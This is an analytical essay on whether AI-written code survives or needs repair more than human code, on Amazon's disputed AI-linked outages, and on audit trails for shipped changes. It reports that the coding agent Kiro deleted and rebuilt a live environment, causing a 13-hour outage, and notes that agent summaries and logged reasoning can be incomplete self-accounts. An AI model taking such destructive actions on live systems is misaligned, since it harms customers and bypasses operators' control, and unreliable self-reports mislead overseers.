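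Researchers rely heavily on commit messages to decide whether a change was a repair. In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) scored each commit by the kinds of file it edited and by words in its subject line, such as the prefix "fix:", and gave unclear cases to a language model. They counted bug fixes, security fixes and reverts as corrective.

A label like this describes the whole commit, so it can be wrong about individual lines. If a programmer stops the double refunds by passing an idempotency key through three functions, the repair edits correct lines in all three, and each counts as a line that needed correcting. If the programmer instead adds a line that checks the refund's status before the retry, the faulty retry line is unchanged and counts as a survivor.

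### Survival curves and hazard ratios

A survival curve shows the share of lines still unchanged at each point after the merge. Recently merged lines need special treatment because they have had less time to change.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 lines, later commits change 100 in the first month, so 90% survive. The study can't follow 300 of the remaining 900 any further, because a team merged them only a month before the data ends. In the second month, commits change 60 of the other 600, so 90% of those survive too. The survival curve is therefore at 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% after two months. Counting the 300 recent lines as survivors would give 84%, and leaving them out from the start would give 77%.

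A hazard ratio compares how quickly two groups lose lines. Suppose that each month, commits change 100 of every 1,000 remaining human lines and 110 of every 1,000 remaining AI-written lines. The hazard ratio is 110 / 100 = 1.1, so a surviving AI-written line is about 10% more likely than a surviving human line to change in the next month. After six months, about 53% of the human lines and 50% of the AI-written lines would remain. A ratio below 1 would mean that the AI-written lines last longer.

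The ratio is an average over the whole period, so it can hide a reversal. In the data Rahman and colleagues used, AI-written lines changed slightly sooner than human-written lines in the first weeks but less often later. The curves crossed after about 45 to 60 days, so a study that stopped after a month could have found the opposite of one that ran for six months.

### Similar replacement, more repairs

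Xia and Miller followed the lines merged into 182 active public repositories from May 2025 to May 2026. By the end, 75.8% of the AI-written lines and 65.6% of the human lines had survived. But the AI-written lines were younger on average, and the two groups were spread unevenly across projects. When Xia and Miller compared lines within the same project and adjusted for the kind of file, the hazard ratio was 1.11, with a 95% interval from 0.85 to 1.45. So later commits replaced AI-written and human lines at about the same overall rate, although the interval does not rule out a fairly large difference.

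Individual projects vary far more than that, so the average is a poor guide to what any one team will see. In one project in Rahman and colleagues' data, later commits changed 17% of 332 lines written by coding agents and 93% of 296 lines written by humans. In another, later commits changed 73% of 30 agent lines and 1% of 1,068 human lines.

Xia and Miller found that AI-written lines were repaired more often, by 49% on one measure and 46% on another measure of the same lines. The 49% is a hazard ratio of 1.49 from a Cox model, which compares repair rates among lines that nobody has replaced yet. The 46% comes from a Fine-Gray model, which keeps lines in the comparison after somebody has replaced them for another reason, such as a new feature, so it is closer to the difference in how many of all the merged lines are eventually repaired. Both estimates are uncertain. The interval for the 1.49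 runs from 1.05 to 2.12, so the true increase could be as small as 5% or more than 100%.

Most lines needed no bug fix, whether AI or a human wrote them. After 180 days, bug-fixing commits had changed 4.0% of AI-written lines and 2.7% of human-written lines. The gap opened in the first few weeks and stayed roughly constant after that.

Repairs also became more common as AI-written code accumulated in a project. When the agents' share of the code was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that a commit in the following month was a repair were about 8% higher. If a quarter of a project's commits were repairs, that would raise the share to about 26.5%. The odds rose by nearly 9% for commits by people, so agents were not making all the extra repairs. Xia and Miller adjusted for the number of commits and for each project's usual level of repairs. A general rise in repairs over the year could still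 have produced this pattern, because the agents' share of the code was also growing.

### Projects that merge without review

To find out why projects differ so much, Xia and Miller calculated a hazard ratio for each of 177 projects and compared it with six project characteristics. The ratio was most clearly linked to the share of merged pull requests that had received no review. It was about 6% higher for each additional 10 percentage points in that share.

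The ratio of an AI-written line's chance of changing in a given month to a human-written line's would be about 25% higher in a project that merges 60% of its pull requests without review than in one that merges 20%. If AI-written and human-written lines last equally long in the 20% project, AI-written lines in the 60% project would be about 25% more likely than human-written ones to change in any given month. The 95% interval for that increase runs from almost nothing to 56%.

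These ratios count every replacement, including those made to add features or tidy code, so the link between review and a lower ratio is not specific to repairs. Suppose reviewers mostly ask for changes to names and layout. The agent makes those edits before the merge, so the study doesn't count them. Without review, a colleague might make the same edits a week later, and each edited line would count as a replacement. Review would then lower the ratio even if it prevented no faults.

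The projects may also differ in ways unrelated to review. A team in a hurry might skip reviews and also have its agents write rough first versions that it plans to replace. Rewriting all its code quickly would not in itself raise a team's ratio, because its human-written lines would disappear just as fast. The share of pull requests without review also includes human ones, so the study doesn't show that the unreviewed changes were the ones somebody later replaced.

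Together, the six characteristics explain only about 6% of the variation between projects. Xia and Miller chose them after screening a longer list against the data, which makes a barely significant result less convincing. They also write that weaker testing, like missing reviews, tended to go with higher ratios, but in their estimates the projects that changed test files more often had higher ratios, though not significantly.

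Review may well prevent faults. To test this, a project could randomly choose which agent-written changes people review before the merge, then compare the faults later found in the reviewed and unreviewed changes.

### Eighty-eight analyses of the same code

Rahman and colleagues tested how much results like these depend on the researchers' choices. They took 854,139 lines from 2,802 pull requests in 215 public repositories and tried 88 ways of comparing how long AI-written and human-written lines lasted. Teams had merged all the pull requests before August 2025, and the researchers followed the lines until the end of that year. The agents that wrote the code are therefore more than a year old, and newer ones may do better or worse.

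The result depends partly on which files are included. Projects often store copies of outside libraries, or files that a program generates, and replace them whole. About 205,000 lines were in such files, nearly all in human pull requests and most in one bundled file. With those lines included, the comparison across all projects gave a hazard ratio of about 0.38, which would mean AI-written code lasts far longer. Without them and a few thousand other generated lines, the ratio was about 0.9.

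Another choice is how much weight to give a large pull request. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026), the team's earlier study of the same pull requests, gives a hypothetical example. One pull request adds 10,000 lines, which someone reformats a week later. Another 99 add 10 lines each, which nobody changes. The share of code that has changed is 91% if every line counts equally, but 1% if every pull request does.

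### Why the result for Devin kept changing

Devin is a coding agent that developers give whole tasks, and the researchers analysed it separately. One of its pull requests contained 36,537 lines, about 42% of all its lines in the data. By the end of 2025, later commits had changed only 4.8% of them. The comparison with human code across all projects therefore depended on what the researchers counted:

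| Each of these counts equally | Hazard ratio for Devin | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Line | 0.90 | 0.43 to 1.89 |
| Pull request | 1.19 | 0.91 to 1.55 |
| Block of neighbouring lines | 1.56 | 1.07 to 2.28 |

Devin's code seems to last slightly longer than human code when counted by line, but to change much sooner when counted by block. Excluding one huge pull request raises the estimate by line from 0.90 to 1.42.

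The conclusion depended even more on how the researchers calculated uncertainty. In the lingo.dev project, one commit restyled 128 of Devin's lines to satisfy an automatic style check. Those 128 changes came from one decision, so they provide little more evidence about Devin than one change would. For the estimate by line, treating all lines as independent gives a far too narrow interval of 0.88 to 0.91, which looks like firm evidence that Devin's code lasts longer. Allowing for lines in the same repository tending to change together widens the interval to the 0.43 to 1.89 in the table.

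Rahman and colleagues ran 22 analyses comparing Devin's code with human code across all projects, and calculated the uncertainty of each in three ways:

| Lines that may change together | Devin's code changed sooner | No clear difference | Devin's code lasted longer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None; every line is independent | 15 | 2 | 5 |
| Lines from the same pull request | 9 | 13 | 0 |
| Lines from the same repository | 3 | 18 | 1 |

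Grouping lines by repository is the most sensible of the three groupings, because code in one project shares the same maintainers, style rules and big rewrites. Even the three remaining "sooner" results may be due to chance. When the researchers randomly shuffled the authorship labels, about 35% of the shuffles produced at least three such results.

They also compared Devin's code only with human code from the same repositories. With standard errors clustered by repository, they found no difference in any of those 22 analyses. But only 31 repositories contained both kinds of code, so the main comparison could reliably detect only a difference of about threefold or more. The data are therefore insufficient to determine whether Devin's code lasts for more or less time than human code.

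### Code from supervised agents

The results were more consistent for Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, which the researchers call human-supervised because a developer directs their work. With errors grouped by repository, 24 of 44 analyses found that this code lasted longer than human code, 19 found no clear difference, and one, which used the unreliable line-number method, found that it changed sooner. Shuffled labels usually produced well under 24 "longer" results.

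Most of the evidence comes from Copilot code. In the 53 repositories that contained both Copilot and human code, a Copilot line was about a third less likely to change at any given time than a human-written line. For the other three agents, the uncertainty intervals included the possibility of no difference.

Nobody has shown why Copilot's code lasts longer. Lines in new files and test files tend to last, and supervised agents wrote more of both. But adjusting for this and for each file's age and activity barely changed the estimate for the four agents together, from 0.81 to 0.84. Developers may give Copilot small, self-contained tasks, or correct its work before merging it. They may also avoid changing code they didn't write.

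Within the same projects, the difference for the four agents together was clearest when the researchers counted only edits that changed the structure of the code, such as adding a condition, and ignored edits that changed only names, values or formatting. The ratio was then 0.72, with an interval from 0.48 to 0.92. Ignoring formatting makes sense, but ignoring values can leave out fixes to serious faults. For example, correcting the block size that limited Bun's filenames would not count as a change.

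### When the label decides the result

Rahman and colleagues also repeated Xia and Miller's comparison of repair rates on their own data. When they labelled commits mainly by keywords, AI-written lines were repaired at 0.68 times the rate of human-written lines. When they used language models to label them, the figure was 1.37 times. Neither result is statistically significant, but changing the labelling method reversed the direction of the estimated difference.

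One commit restyled 128 lines written by Devin. Its message began with "fix:", so the keyword rules classified it as a repair, but two of the three language models classified it as an improvement to working code. When the count is by line, that one label moves 128 lines from one category to another.

The language models agreed with human judgement much more closely than keyword rules did. The researchers labelled 618 commits by hand and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Keyword rules scored 0.38 and the language models about 0.7. Two people who labelled the same commits scored 0.68 with each other, so even the human labels are somewhat uncertain. Keyword rules can also match irrelevant text. In the earlier study, a search for the security term "auth" matched the "Co-authored-by" line that agents add to their commits, which made changes to agent code look unusually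 preventive.

After correcting for labelling errors, the researchers found that repairs made up about a quarter of the commits that changed each group's code: 24.8% for supervised agents, 26.1% for Devin and 23.1% for people. These shares don't show how often the code was repaired, because if one group's code changes less often overall, the same share means fewer repairs.

This doesn't show that Xia and Miller were wrong. They also used rules first, but their labels agreed with one author's own labels at 0.94 on a sample of 100 commits, so their rules were probably much better. The 1.37 from the language models is fairly close to their 1.49. I'd still want to see their 182 repositories labelled a second way before relying on the 49%.

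### Who repairs agent code

Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, avoided the problem of labelling individual lines by matching pull requests. For each merged pull request, they looked for a later one that was merged within 30 days, had a bug-fix label and edited at least one of the same files. A language model then judged whether the later pull request repaired the earlier one. A person checked a sample of the repairs the model identified and confirmed about 90% of them.

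Among 4,505 agent pull requests, 22.9% had a possible repair, meaning a later bug fix in the same file, but only 4.5% had a confirmed one. Most of these later fixes therefore addressed unrelated problems. Unrelated fixes also made He and colleagues' results less clear.

Agent changes still needed confirmed repairs more often than human changes over the same period (3.7% against 2.3%). Within the same projects, the odds of a repair were 1.62 times as high for agent changes, with an interval from 1.10 to 2.39. This result, reached by a different method, supports Xia and Miller's finding, although the comparison doesn't adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes.

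The studies seem to contradict each other about who does the repairing:

| Study | What it counted | Who did the work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Confirmed repairs within 30 days | The same agent 69.6%, people 27.4%, another agent or bot 3.0% |
| Xia and Miller | AI-written lines that bug fixes replaced | People a little over half, agents the rest |
| Rahman and colleagues | All commits that changed agent code | People 87.7%, agents 12.3% |

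The differences in the middle column probably explain much of the contradiction. People add features to agent code, reformat it and delete it, so they can make most of the changes even if agents make most of the early repairs. The shorter period alone doesn't explain the difference, because Rahman and colleagues found that even within 30 days, agents made only about a quarter of the follow-up pull requests to Devin's code and 13% of those to code from supervised agents. The studies also identify AI authorship differently, so a fix that a developer commits with an agent's help may count as the developer's in one study and the agent's in another.

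An agent may open a repair for a fault that a person found, for example when a user complains and a developer passes the complaint to the agent. The 69.6% therefore reflects who wrote the repairs, but not how much human attention it took to find out they were needed.

### New warnings in merged bug fixes

A repair can also introduce new problems. In *Beyond Bug Fixes*, Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026) examined 1,210 merged bug fixes that agents wrote for Python projects. They ran SonarQube, a program that searches code for likely problems, on each project before and after the merge, and counted the new warnings.

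By their counts, 190 of the fixes (about 16%) added at least one warning. Of the 1,190 new warnings, 1,059 concerned code that is hard to maintain, such as repeated text or overly complicated functions, 83 marked security-sensitive code that somebody should check, and only 48 were likely bugs. A single pull request from Cursor accounted for 233 of the warnings, so the total is a poor guide to how many warnings a typical fix adds.

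The most common likely bug was a function call with the wrong number of arguments (23 cases). In Python, such a call normally fails whenever it runs, so if these warnings are right, the projects' passing tests probably never ran the affected lines.

Cynthia and colleagues had no human fixes to compare with, so their study can't show whether agents add more problems than people do. Xia and Miller made that comparison for commits of all kinds. AI-written commits added 1.14 times as many security warnings per changed line of source code as human commits did, and 1.51 times as many serious warnings. These estimates are more precise than the repair rates, but a warning doesn't prove that the code has a fault.

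### What survival cannot measure

The shop's refund code shows why a line's age is a poor measure of its quality:

| | The line stays | Somebody replaces it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct line | It still pays each refund once | The shop moves to another payment provider |
| Wrong line | It pays some refunds twice, and nobody notices | A programmer finds the fault and repairs it |

A survival rate is the sum of the two entries in the left-hand column, even though one of them is the shop's most expensive outcome. Like the company's repair rate, it can look better when people check less.

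The right-hand column also mixes good and bad outcomes. Rahman and colleagues read 20 commits in which Devin had changed its own earlier code. In 14 of them, Devin was finishing the original feature or fix, or doing the next in a series of similar tasks. Across all the projects, about 19% of the edits that altered a line's text changed only its spacing.

Even when merged code stays almost unchanged, it is hard to tell why. More than 95% of the lines in Devin's huge pull request were still unchanged at the end of 2025. The code may work well, or nobody may have had a reason to open those files.

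## Amazon's outages and the dispute over their cause

Between December 2025 and March 2026, Amazon had several disruptions in live systems that newspapers linked to its own AI tools. The company disputed most of those links. After an outage, people know the harm first and have to work back to the change, whereas the history of a public project shows when a line changed but rarely whether it did any harm.

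The disruptions affected both Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other businesses, and the separate retail business, which runs the shop at Amazon.com. In the reports, "AI-related" can mean that an AI system wrote the code, that an agent acted on a live system, or that a person followed an AI tool's advice. Reading code before a merge can catch faults in AI-written code, but it won't stop an agent from deleting a running server, and it can catch bad advice only if the engineer acts on it by writing code.

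### Cost Explorer, December 2025

In mid-December 2025, AWS customers in mainland China lost access to Cost Explorer, a tool that shows what they spend. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that the disruption lasted 13 hours, citing four people familiar with the matter, according to GeekWire. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

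An environment here is the set of servers and settings that a service runs on. *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (Quinn, 2026) says that Kiro replaced the environment using CloudFormation, an AWS tool that builds environments from a written description. Rebuilding from scratch is often a sensible way to fix a test environment, but on a live system customers lose the service until the rebuild finishes.

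In a statement on 20 February, Amazon confirmed the interruption but attributed it to "user error", specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions). According to The Decoder, the company told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that AI's involvement was a coincidence. It added that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts.

The newspaper's February article, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, adds that Amazon's AI tools had the same permissions as the people operating them, according to employees. The engineers didn't need a second person's approval, which is normally required. Kiro therefore probably stayed within its permissions, and an automatic check of those permissions would have allowed the deletion.

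Employees also described a disruption involving Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's AI coding tools. Amazon told the Financial Times that this had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". It then issued a statement calling the claim of a second AWS event "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. These answers are compatible, but anyone who read only the statement could easily conclude that the disruption had never happened.

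| | Cost Explorer | The Q Developer incident |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What changed | Kiro deleted and rebuilt a live environment | An AI tool tried to fix an unspecified problem |
| AI's reported part | An agent acted on a live system | Employees say engineers let an agent work without intervening |
| Missing or weak safeguard | Permissions were too broad, and nobody else had to approve | Nobody else had to approve |
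| Still disputed | Whether to blame Kiro's decision or the permissions | Whether it was an AWS incident |

The extent of the Cost Explorer disruption is also unclear. Amazon says it affected one of 39 regions, while Quinn says it affected AWS's entire mainland China partition, a separately run part of the service. Both could be right if Cost Explorer served the whole partition from one region. Either way, the disruption was much smaller than the 15-hour AWS outage of October 2025, which Amazon blamed on a bug in its automation software, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

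Amazon says it received no customer inquiries about the interruption, and cites this as evidence that it was small. That is reasonable, but it also shows that a team can't rely on complaints to find problems. If a tool can be down for 13 hours without anyone writing in, a subtly wrong figure in the same tool could go unnoticed for much longer.

### The retail site, March 2026

On 5 March 2026, Amazon's shopping site and app failed for nearly six hours. Affected customers couldn't check out, see prices or open their account details. More than 22,000 users reported problems to the tracking site Downdetector, according to *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026). Amazon blamed "a software code deployment". *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the outage was one of four high-severity incidents on the retail site in a week.

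Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president in the retail business, asked staff to attend a normally optional operations meeting on 10 March to discuss the site's problems. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quotes a briefing note that described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning each fault affected a lot at once. The factors listed in the note included "Gen-AI assisted changes" and new uses of generative AI that lacked fully established safeguards.

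Amazon replied on 11 March that the meeting had covered a few unrelated incidents and that only one involved AI tools. In that case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company said none of the incidents involved AI-written code or AWS.

Amazon didn't specify in its statement which incident involved the wiki. Roytburg's headline links it to the site's crash, and Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* discusses the two together. They may be the same incident, since an engineer could have followed the advice by deploying code, or they may be separate incidents among the week's four.

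| | The outage of nearly six hours | The incident with the wiki |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What changed | Amazon made an erroneous code deployment | An engineer acted on bad advice; the statement doesn't describe the action |
| AI's reported part | None, unless this was also the incident with the wiki | An AI tool gave the advice |
| Missing or weak safeguard | Nothing stopped the deployment or reversed it quickly | The wiki was out of date, and Amazon's systems let the error spread too far |
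| Still disputed | Whether AI contributed | Whether the AI tool was part of the cause |

### How far the accounts conflict

The briefing note and Amazon's reply could both be accurate. Roytburg writes that the pattern in the note went back to the third quarter, while Amazon's reply covers about a week of outages. Several AI-assisted changes could have caused trouble since the previous summer even if only one did that week. An "AI-assisted" change can also be one that an engineer made by hand on an AI tool's advice, so the note could be accurate even if no AI-written code was involved.

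The Financial Times, which saw both versions, reported that somebody deleted the reference to generative AI before the meeting. The writers may have found that it was wrong, or managers may have disliked how it looked. Deciding between these explanations would require the incident records.

The reported sign-off rule is harder to reconcile with Amazon's answers. In the Financial Times version, junior and mid-level engineers "require" sign-off from more senior engineers on AI-assisted changes, which could describe an existing practice. The Ars Technica version of the article, reproduced by SoylentNews (2026), says they "will now require" it, which implies a new rule. The Decoder also understood the rule as new, since Amazon already had ordinary code review.

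In its published statement, Amazon denies only that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. But the company told Rogelberg that junior and mid-level engineers don't need this sign-off at all, which contradicts both wordings. Amazon also says that the Financial Times corrected some of its initial assertions, but doesn't specify which ones.

Amazon does seem to have tightened approval in another way. NDTV, citing internal documents reported by Business Insider, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 systems that directly affect shoppers. Engineers had to document each change and get two reviews before deploying it. Roytburg cites a CNBC report that Treadwell planned "controlled friction" for the most critical parts of the shop. If the two-review rule covers all changes to these systems, whether or not AI helped, Amazon can deny having an AI-specific rule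 while requiring more human approval of many AI-assisted changes.

### User error or AI error

Amazon argues that the Cost Explorer disruption could have happened with any developer tool or through manual action. An engineer with the same role could indeed have deleted the environment by hand, because the role's permissions allowed it. Amazon calls those permissions the cause, while its critics point to the decision to delete a live environment. The outage required both, so preventing either would have prevented it.

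A good incident review can establish the order of events, the conditions necessary for the failure and the safeguards that would have stopped it. The Decoder mentions an internal postmortem of the December outage, and Amazon says it reviews incidents whether or not they affected customers. The emphasis on permissions makes sense for preventing a repeat, because a role with fewer permissions blocks a bad deletion no matter who decides on it.

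It is much harder to learn from one incident whether a person would have made the same decision. Suppose an engineer given this task would delete the live environment once in 10,000 attempts, and an agent once in 200. The agent would make the outage 50 times as likely, even though both would need the same excessive permissions to cause it. Amazon could estimate the agent's rate by giving Kiro the same task a few hundred times in a copy of the environment, with the original instructions and settings.

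Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. The significance of that statement depends on whether anyone compared how often mistakes happened with and without the tools.

Amazon says the cause of the wiki incident was "unrelated to AI", although the engineer was following an AI tool's advice. An engineer reading the outdated page directly could have made the same mistake, but might have noticed an old date or the name of a system that no longer exists. A confident summary can leave both out. A review could check what the tool showed the engineer.

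### Whether senior sign-off would have helped

The reported rule came from the retail business, so it would not have covered Cost Explorer. A similar rule at AWS might have prevented the deletion, because a senior colleague who saw that Kiro was about to delete a live environment would probably have refused to approve it. But the colleague would have had to see the planned deletion, not just the request to fix a problem. If the engineer was already senior, a rule for junior and mid-level staff would not have applied.

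AWS's remedies included mandatory peer review for access to production (live) systems. The Stack questions whether this refers to an agent's access. If a colleague approves access once and the agent can then act without further approval, the same deletion could happen again. Jacobs, in *Amazon spent $1.8 million on a failed AI project*, reports that the company also limited what its AI coding tools may do. These limits are probably the stronger protection because they don't depend on a reviewer noticing a problem.

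In the wiki incident, the rule would have applied only if the engineer considered the change AI-assisted, and someone who asks an AI tool a question and then types the command may not. A senior engineer might have known that the wiki page was out of date, or might have learned the system from the same page and not noticed the problem. Amazon says it updated its internal guidance. Limiting how far one team's error can spread would also help with mistakes that don't involve AI.

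If AI played no part in the six-hour outage, a rule requiring sign-off on AI-assisted changes would not have applied. A rule requiring two reviews of every change to a critical system would have applied either way, but a reviewer who reads only the code can miss an error in how someone deploys it. Releasing the change to a few servers first, and automatically restoring the old version if orders fell, would have offered protection against errors in both the code and its deployment.

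Senior engineers may not be much better at judging the new uses of AI described in the briefing note, which had no established good practices. They would also have more changes to approve, and at the company that He and colleagues studied, a growing number of changes led to more silent approvals. Quinn points out that Amazon's peer review relies on experienced people while the company has been laying off thousands.

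### What incident counts leave out

Taking the Financial Times's count of four retail incidents and Amazon's count of one that involved AI, AI played a part in a quarter of them. Whether that is a lot depends on how many changes AI assisted. Suppose engineers made 100,000 changes in that period:

| AI-assisted changes | Incidents per 100,000 AI-assisted changes | Incidents per 100,000 other changes |
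| --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 | 20 | 3.2 |
| 25,000 | 4 | 4 |
| 80,000 | 1.25 | 15 |

Depending on what share of all changes were AI-assisted, the same four incidents could make AI-assisted changes look about six times as likely as other changes to cause an incident, or only one-twelfth as likely. Even if that share were known, one AI-related incident is too few for a reliable rate. A rise or fall in the number of incidents is also hard to interpret. Amazon engineers told the Financial Times that job cuts had increased the number of urgent incidents they handled each day, which the company disputes.

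Even a reliable incident rate wouldn't show what share of AI-assisted changes are wrong, because most faults never cause an outage. In *Amazon is determined to use AI for everything* (Bansal, 2026), a developer called Dina describes spending most of her time correcting or reverting Kiro's flawed code. When she catches a fault before it affects the service, there is no incident to review. Her account doesn't show how common such faults are either, since she is one developer.

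In *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, a memo published by Terkowitz (2026), the company's engineering leaders recommend judging work by its long-term outcomes, but admit that these take time to appear and are hard to separate from other trends. They call counts of code changes and reviews deeply flawed, although they expect these counts to keep correlating with results for some time. Requiring more sign-offs will certainly produce more reviews, whether or not fewer wrong changes reach customers.

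Some expensive failures don't interrupt a service. Jacobs describes an Amazon project that used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to match author information with product listings. It failed after costing $1.8 million, 860% over an implied budget of about $190,000, and the problem went undetected for five months. Amazon objected that the newspaper was "cherry-picking" small, isolated examples. The objection is fair, because readers can't tell how common such failures are from the ones that make the news.

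## Records that let someone reconstruct a shipped change

Outsiders can't settle the dispute over Amazon's outages because they can't see the company's incident records. Amazon's own engineers would have nearly the same problem if nobody had kept those records, since most of them can't be recreated later. An audit trail is a set of records that lets someone who wasn't involved reconstruct what changed, who or what changed it, which checks ran and what shipped. A full trail runs from the first request to the effects on users. Most of the evidence below on how such records work in practice covers only one early step, labelling AI-written code when someone submits it.

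### A trail for the refund change

Suppose that two months after the online shop deployed its refund change, an accountant notices that the payment provider has paid out more than the shop's books show. The engineer who approved the change has left, and the manager only vaguely remembers asking for it. Nine records would let somebody else work out what happened:

| Record | Question it answers | What the shop loses without it |
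| --- | --- | --- |
| The request and later clarifications | What did the manager want? | Any way to tell a misunderstanding from a bad requirement |
| Agent and model version | What produced the edit? | A list of other changes that may share the fault |
| Session log | What did the agent read, run and consider? | Evidence of whether it thought about double payments |
| Edited code | What exactly changed? | A safe way to repair or undo the change |
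| Checks, with their versions and results | What did a pass mean that day? | The ability to repeat the checks, because the tests may have changed since |
| Approver | Who accepted which version of the code? | Somebody to ask, and proof that the approval covered the final edit |
| Identity of the built program | Which package contained the change? | Proof that the reviewed code is what ran |
| Time and extent of deployment | Which refunds could the change have affected? | A short list of refunds to examine |
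| Observed effects | What happened to each refund? | A count of the customers paid twice |

The record should include the whole history of the request. An investigator who finds only the final requirement will see that the code meets it and may look for the fault elsewhere. The manager's original message would show that retrying was only a guess.

The shop should record the agent's model version as well as its product name, because a vendor can update the model behind the same name. It should also record the version of the team's own instruction files, since they affect what the agent writes. With these records, the shop can find every other change that the same version made to payment code. They don't guarantee that the agent would produce the same edit again, because a model's output varies between runs.

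The versions of the checks also matter, because correcting a check can change its verdict. On SWE-bench, fixing the program that read the test logs alone changed the verdict on dozens of patches. If the team keeps the raw test output as well as the pass or fail result, someone can run a corrected program on it later.

Deployment times can help show whether a change caused a problem, as well as narrow the search. If the shop put the new package on a tenth of its servers on Monday and the rest on Wednesday, both versions were handling refunds in between. If only the servers with the new package issued double refunds during that time, that would be strong evidence that the change caused them. To make that comparison, the shop has to record which package handled each refund.

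### The agent's summary and separate records

When the agent finishes, it writes a summary, such as "Added retries for timed-out refunds. All tests pass." This helps a reviewer who is short on time, but it is a claim by the system whose work is under review. The test service can independently record the test results, the exact code it tested, and the time. An investigator should use that record to establish what happened, and keep the summary as evidence of what the reviewer read before approving the change.

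Birkholz and Heldt's (2026) draft format for session logs sorts entries into messages, tool use, reasoning and events. It also separates records of what code an agent produced from records of how it produced it. Entries for tool use are strong evidence if the program that runs the tools writes them and the agent can't edit them, but messages and reasoning are still the agent's own words.

An agent's logged reasoning can show why it made a choice, such as rejecting an idempotency key because the existing code has no field for one. But if idempotency keys don't appear in the log, the investigator can't conclude that the agent overlooked them, because a model may not write down everything that affects its choices.

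Summaries are more useful when they have to include failures. *AI Coding Assistants*, the Linux kernel documentation's guidance for contributors, requires AI assistants that find and fix bugs to report explicitly if they could not reproduce the bug, or build or test the fix. The human submitter then sends the report.

The agent also needs its own account. If it works through an engineer's login, the live system's log will show the engineer's name whether she or the agent ran a command. Anyone trying to find out who deleted a server would then have to rely on people's memories and whatever session log survives.

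### From reviewed code to the running program

Cryptographic hashes can connect the reviewed code to the package that users run. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, which is 64 characters long for the common SHA-256 function. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and even the slightest edit changes it completely. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 fingerprint.

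Git gives every commit an identifier that is itself a hash, covering all the files, the message and the preceding history. The finished package has a different hash, and nobody can work out one from the other. Build provenance fills this gap with a signed statement about how the package came to exist:

1. A reviewer approves a commit, and the trail records its hash, A.
2. The build service fetches commit A, builds the package and calculates the package's hash, B.
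3. The service signs a statement that it built B from A, using certain build instructions and libraries.
4. Before deployment, another program checks the signature, confirms that A is an approved commit and recalculates B from the package.
5. The deployment system records which servers received B, and when.

The build service signs the statement with a private key that only it should hold. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the statement came from that service and that nobody has altered it since. An investigator can then trace the package on a server back to the approved code.

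SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) sets requirements for provenance, the record of how a piece of software was built. Its first build level requires provenance to exist, and the second requires a hosted build service to sign it. The third also requires the service to isolate builds from one another and keep the signing key away from the steps a project can customise. The in-toto project supplies a common format for these records, which can cover test results as well as builds. It also lets a team define which steps must happen and who may sign for each, so a program can detect a missing step.

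The link between an approved change and the shipped one can be lost before the build. If the project combines an approved pull request with other recent work, the merged commit has a different hash from the approved one, so the records need to include both. In the shop, such a merge could have combined two layers of retries that no reviewer had seen together. Settings outside the package need their own record, because shortening the provider's ten-second limit to one second would not change B.

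A valid signature can also accompany a false statement. *SUNSPOT* (2021), by the security company CrowdStrike, describes an attack on SolarWinds, a maker of network software, in which malware on the build server replaced a source file during builds and then restored the original. A signed statement from that server would have named the original commit, even though the package was built from altered source. If a build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always gives an identical package, a second party can check for this by repeating the build elsewhere and comparing the hashes.

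The refund change could still pay customers twice even if every hash matched and every signature was valid. Matching hashes show that the files are the same, and the provenance shows which service is claimed to have built them and from which source. These records rule out some causes of a fault, such as tampering with the package after the build, but they don't show whether the code does what the shop needed. A signed approval doesn't show that either, because a reviewer can approve code without reading it.

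### Trailers and the Linux kernel

A Git commit message can end with trailers, which are lines with a name and a value. Some coding agents add a "Co-authored-by" trailer with their own name. Trailers are easy to search for and stay in the project's history, but they are ordinary text that a developer can delete or never add. They cover the whole commit, so the label is the same whether the agent wrote 10 of 100 lines or 90. Projects also use different trailer names, which makes it hard to count AI-written changes across projects.

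The Linux kernel tried requiring a trailer that named the agent and the model version, as in `Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus`. This was the first version of its rule, in the kernel documentation for version 7.0. Only a human may add the separate "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies that the contributor has the right to submit the code. That person must review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it.

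In July 2026 the developer Jeff Layton proposed dropping the AI label. He argued that not everybody used it, it advertised AI companies for free, and nobody had decided what the information was for. Pinchart (2026) replied that contributors would still be asked to disclose their tools under a separate kernel document on generated content. Kroah-Hartman (2026), a senior maintainer, wanted to keep the label so he would know to review the patch as AI-assisted work. Another participant also used the information to decide how and how soon to review a patch, but needed only a readable note when the patch arrived, not a trailer.

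The kernel project kept the label but made it less specific. Corbet (2026), who maintains the documentation, circulated a patch by Christian Brauner that reduced the line to `Assisted-by: LLM`, without the model version. That makes sense for reviewers, who have to judge the patch whichever model helped, but someone who later learns that a particular model version made a mistake can't use the shortened label to find its other changes. Another developer, Konstantin Ryabitsev, had his agent add what it was used for, such as design, code or tests, which would give an investigator more information than "LLM" alone.

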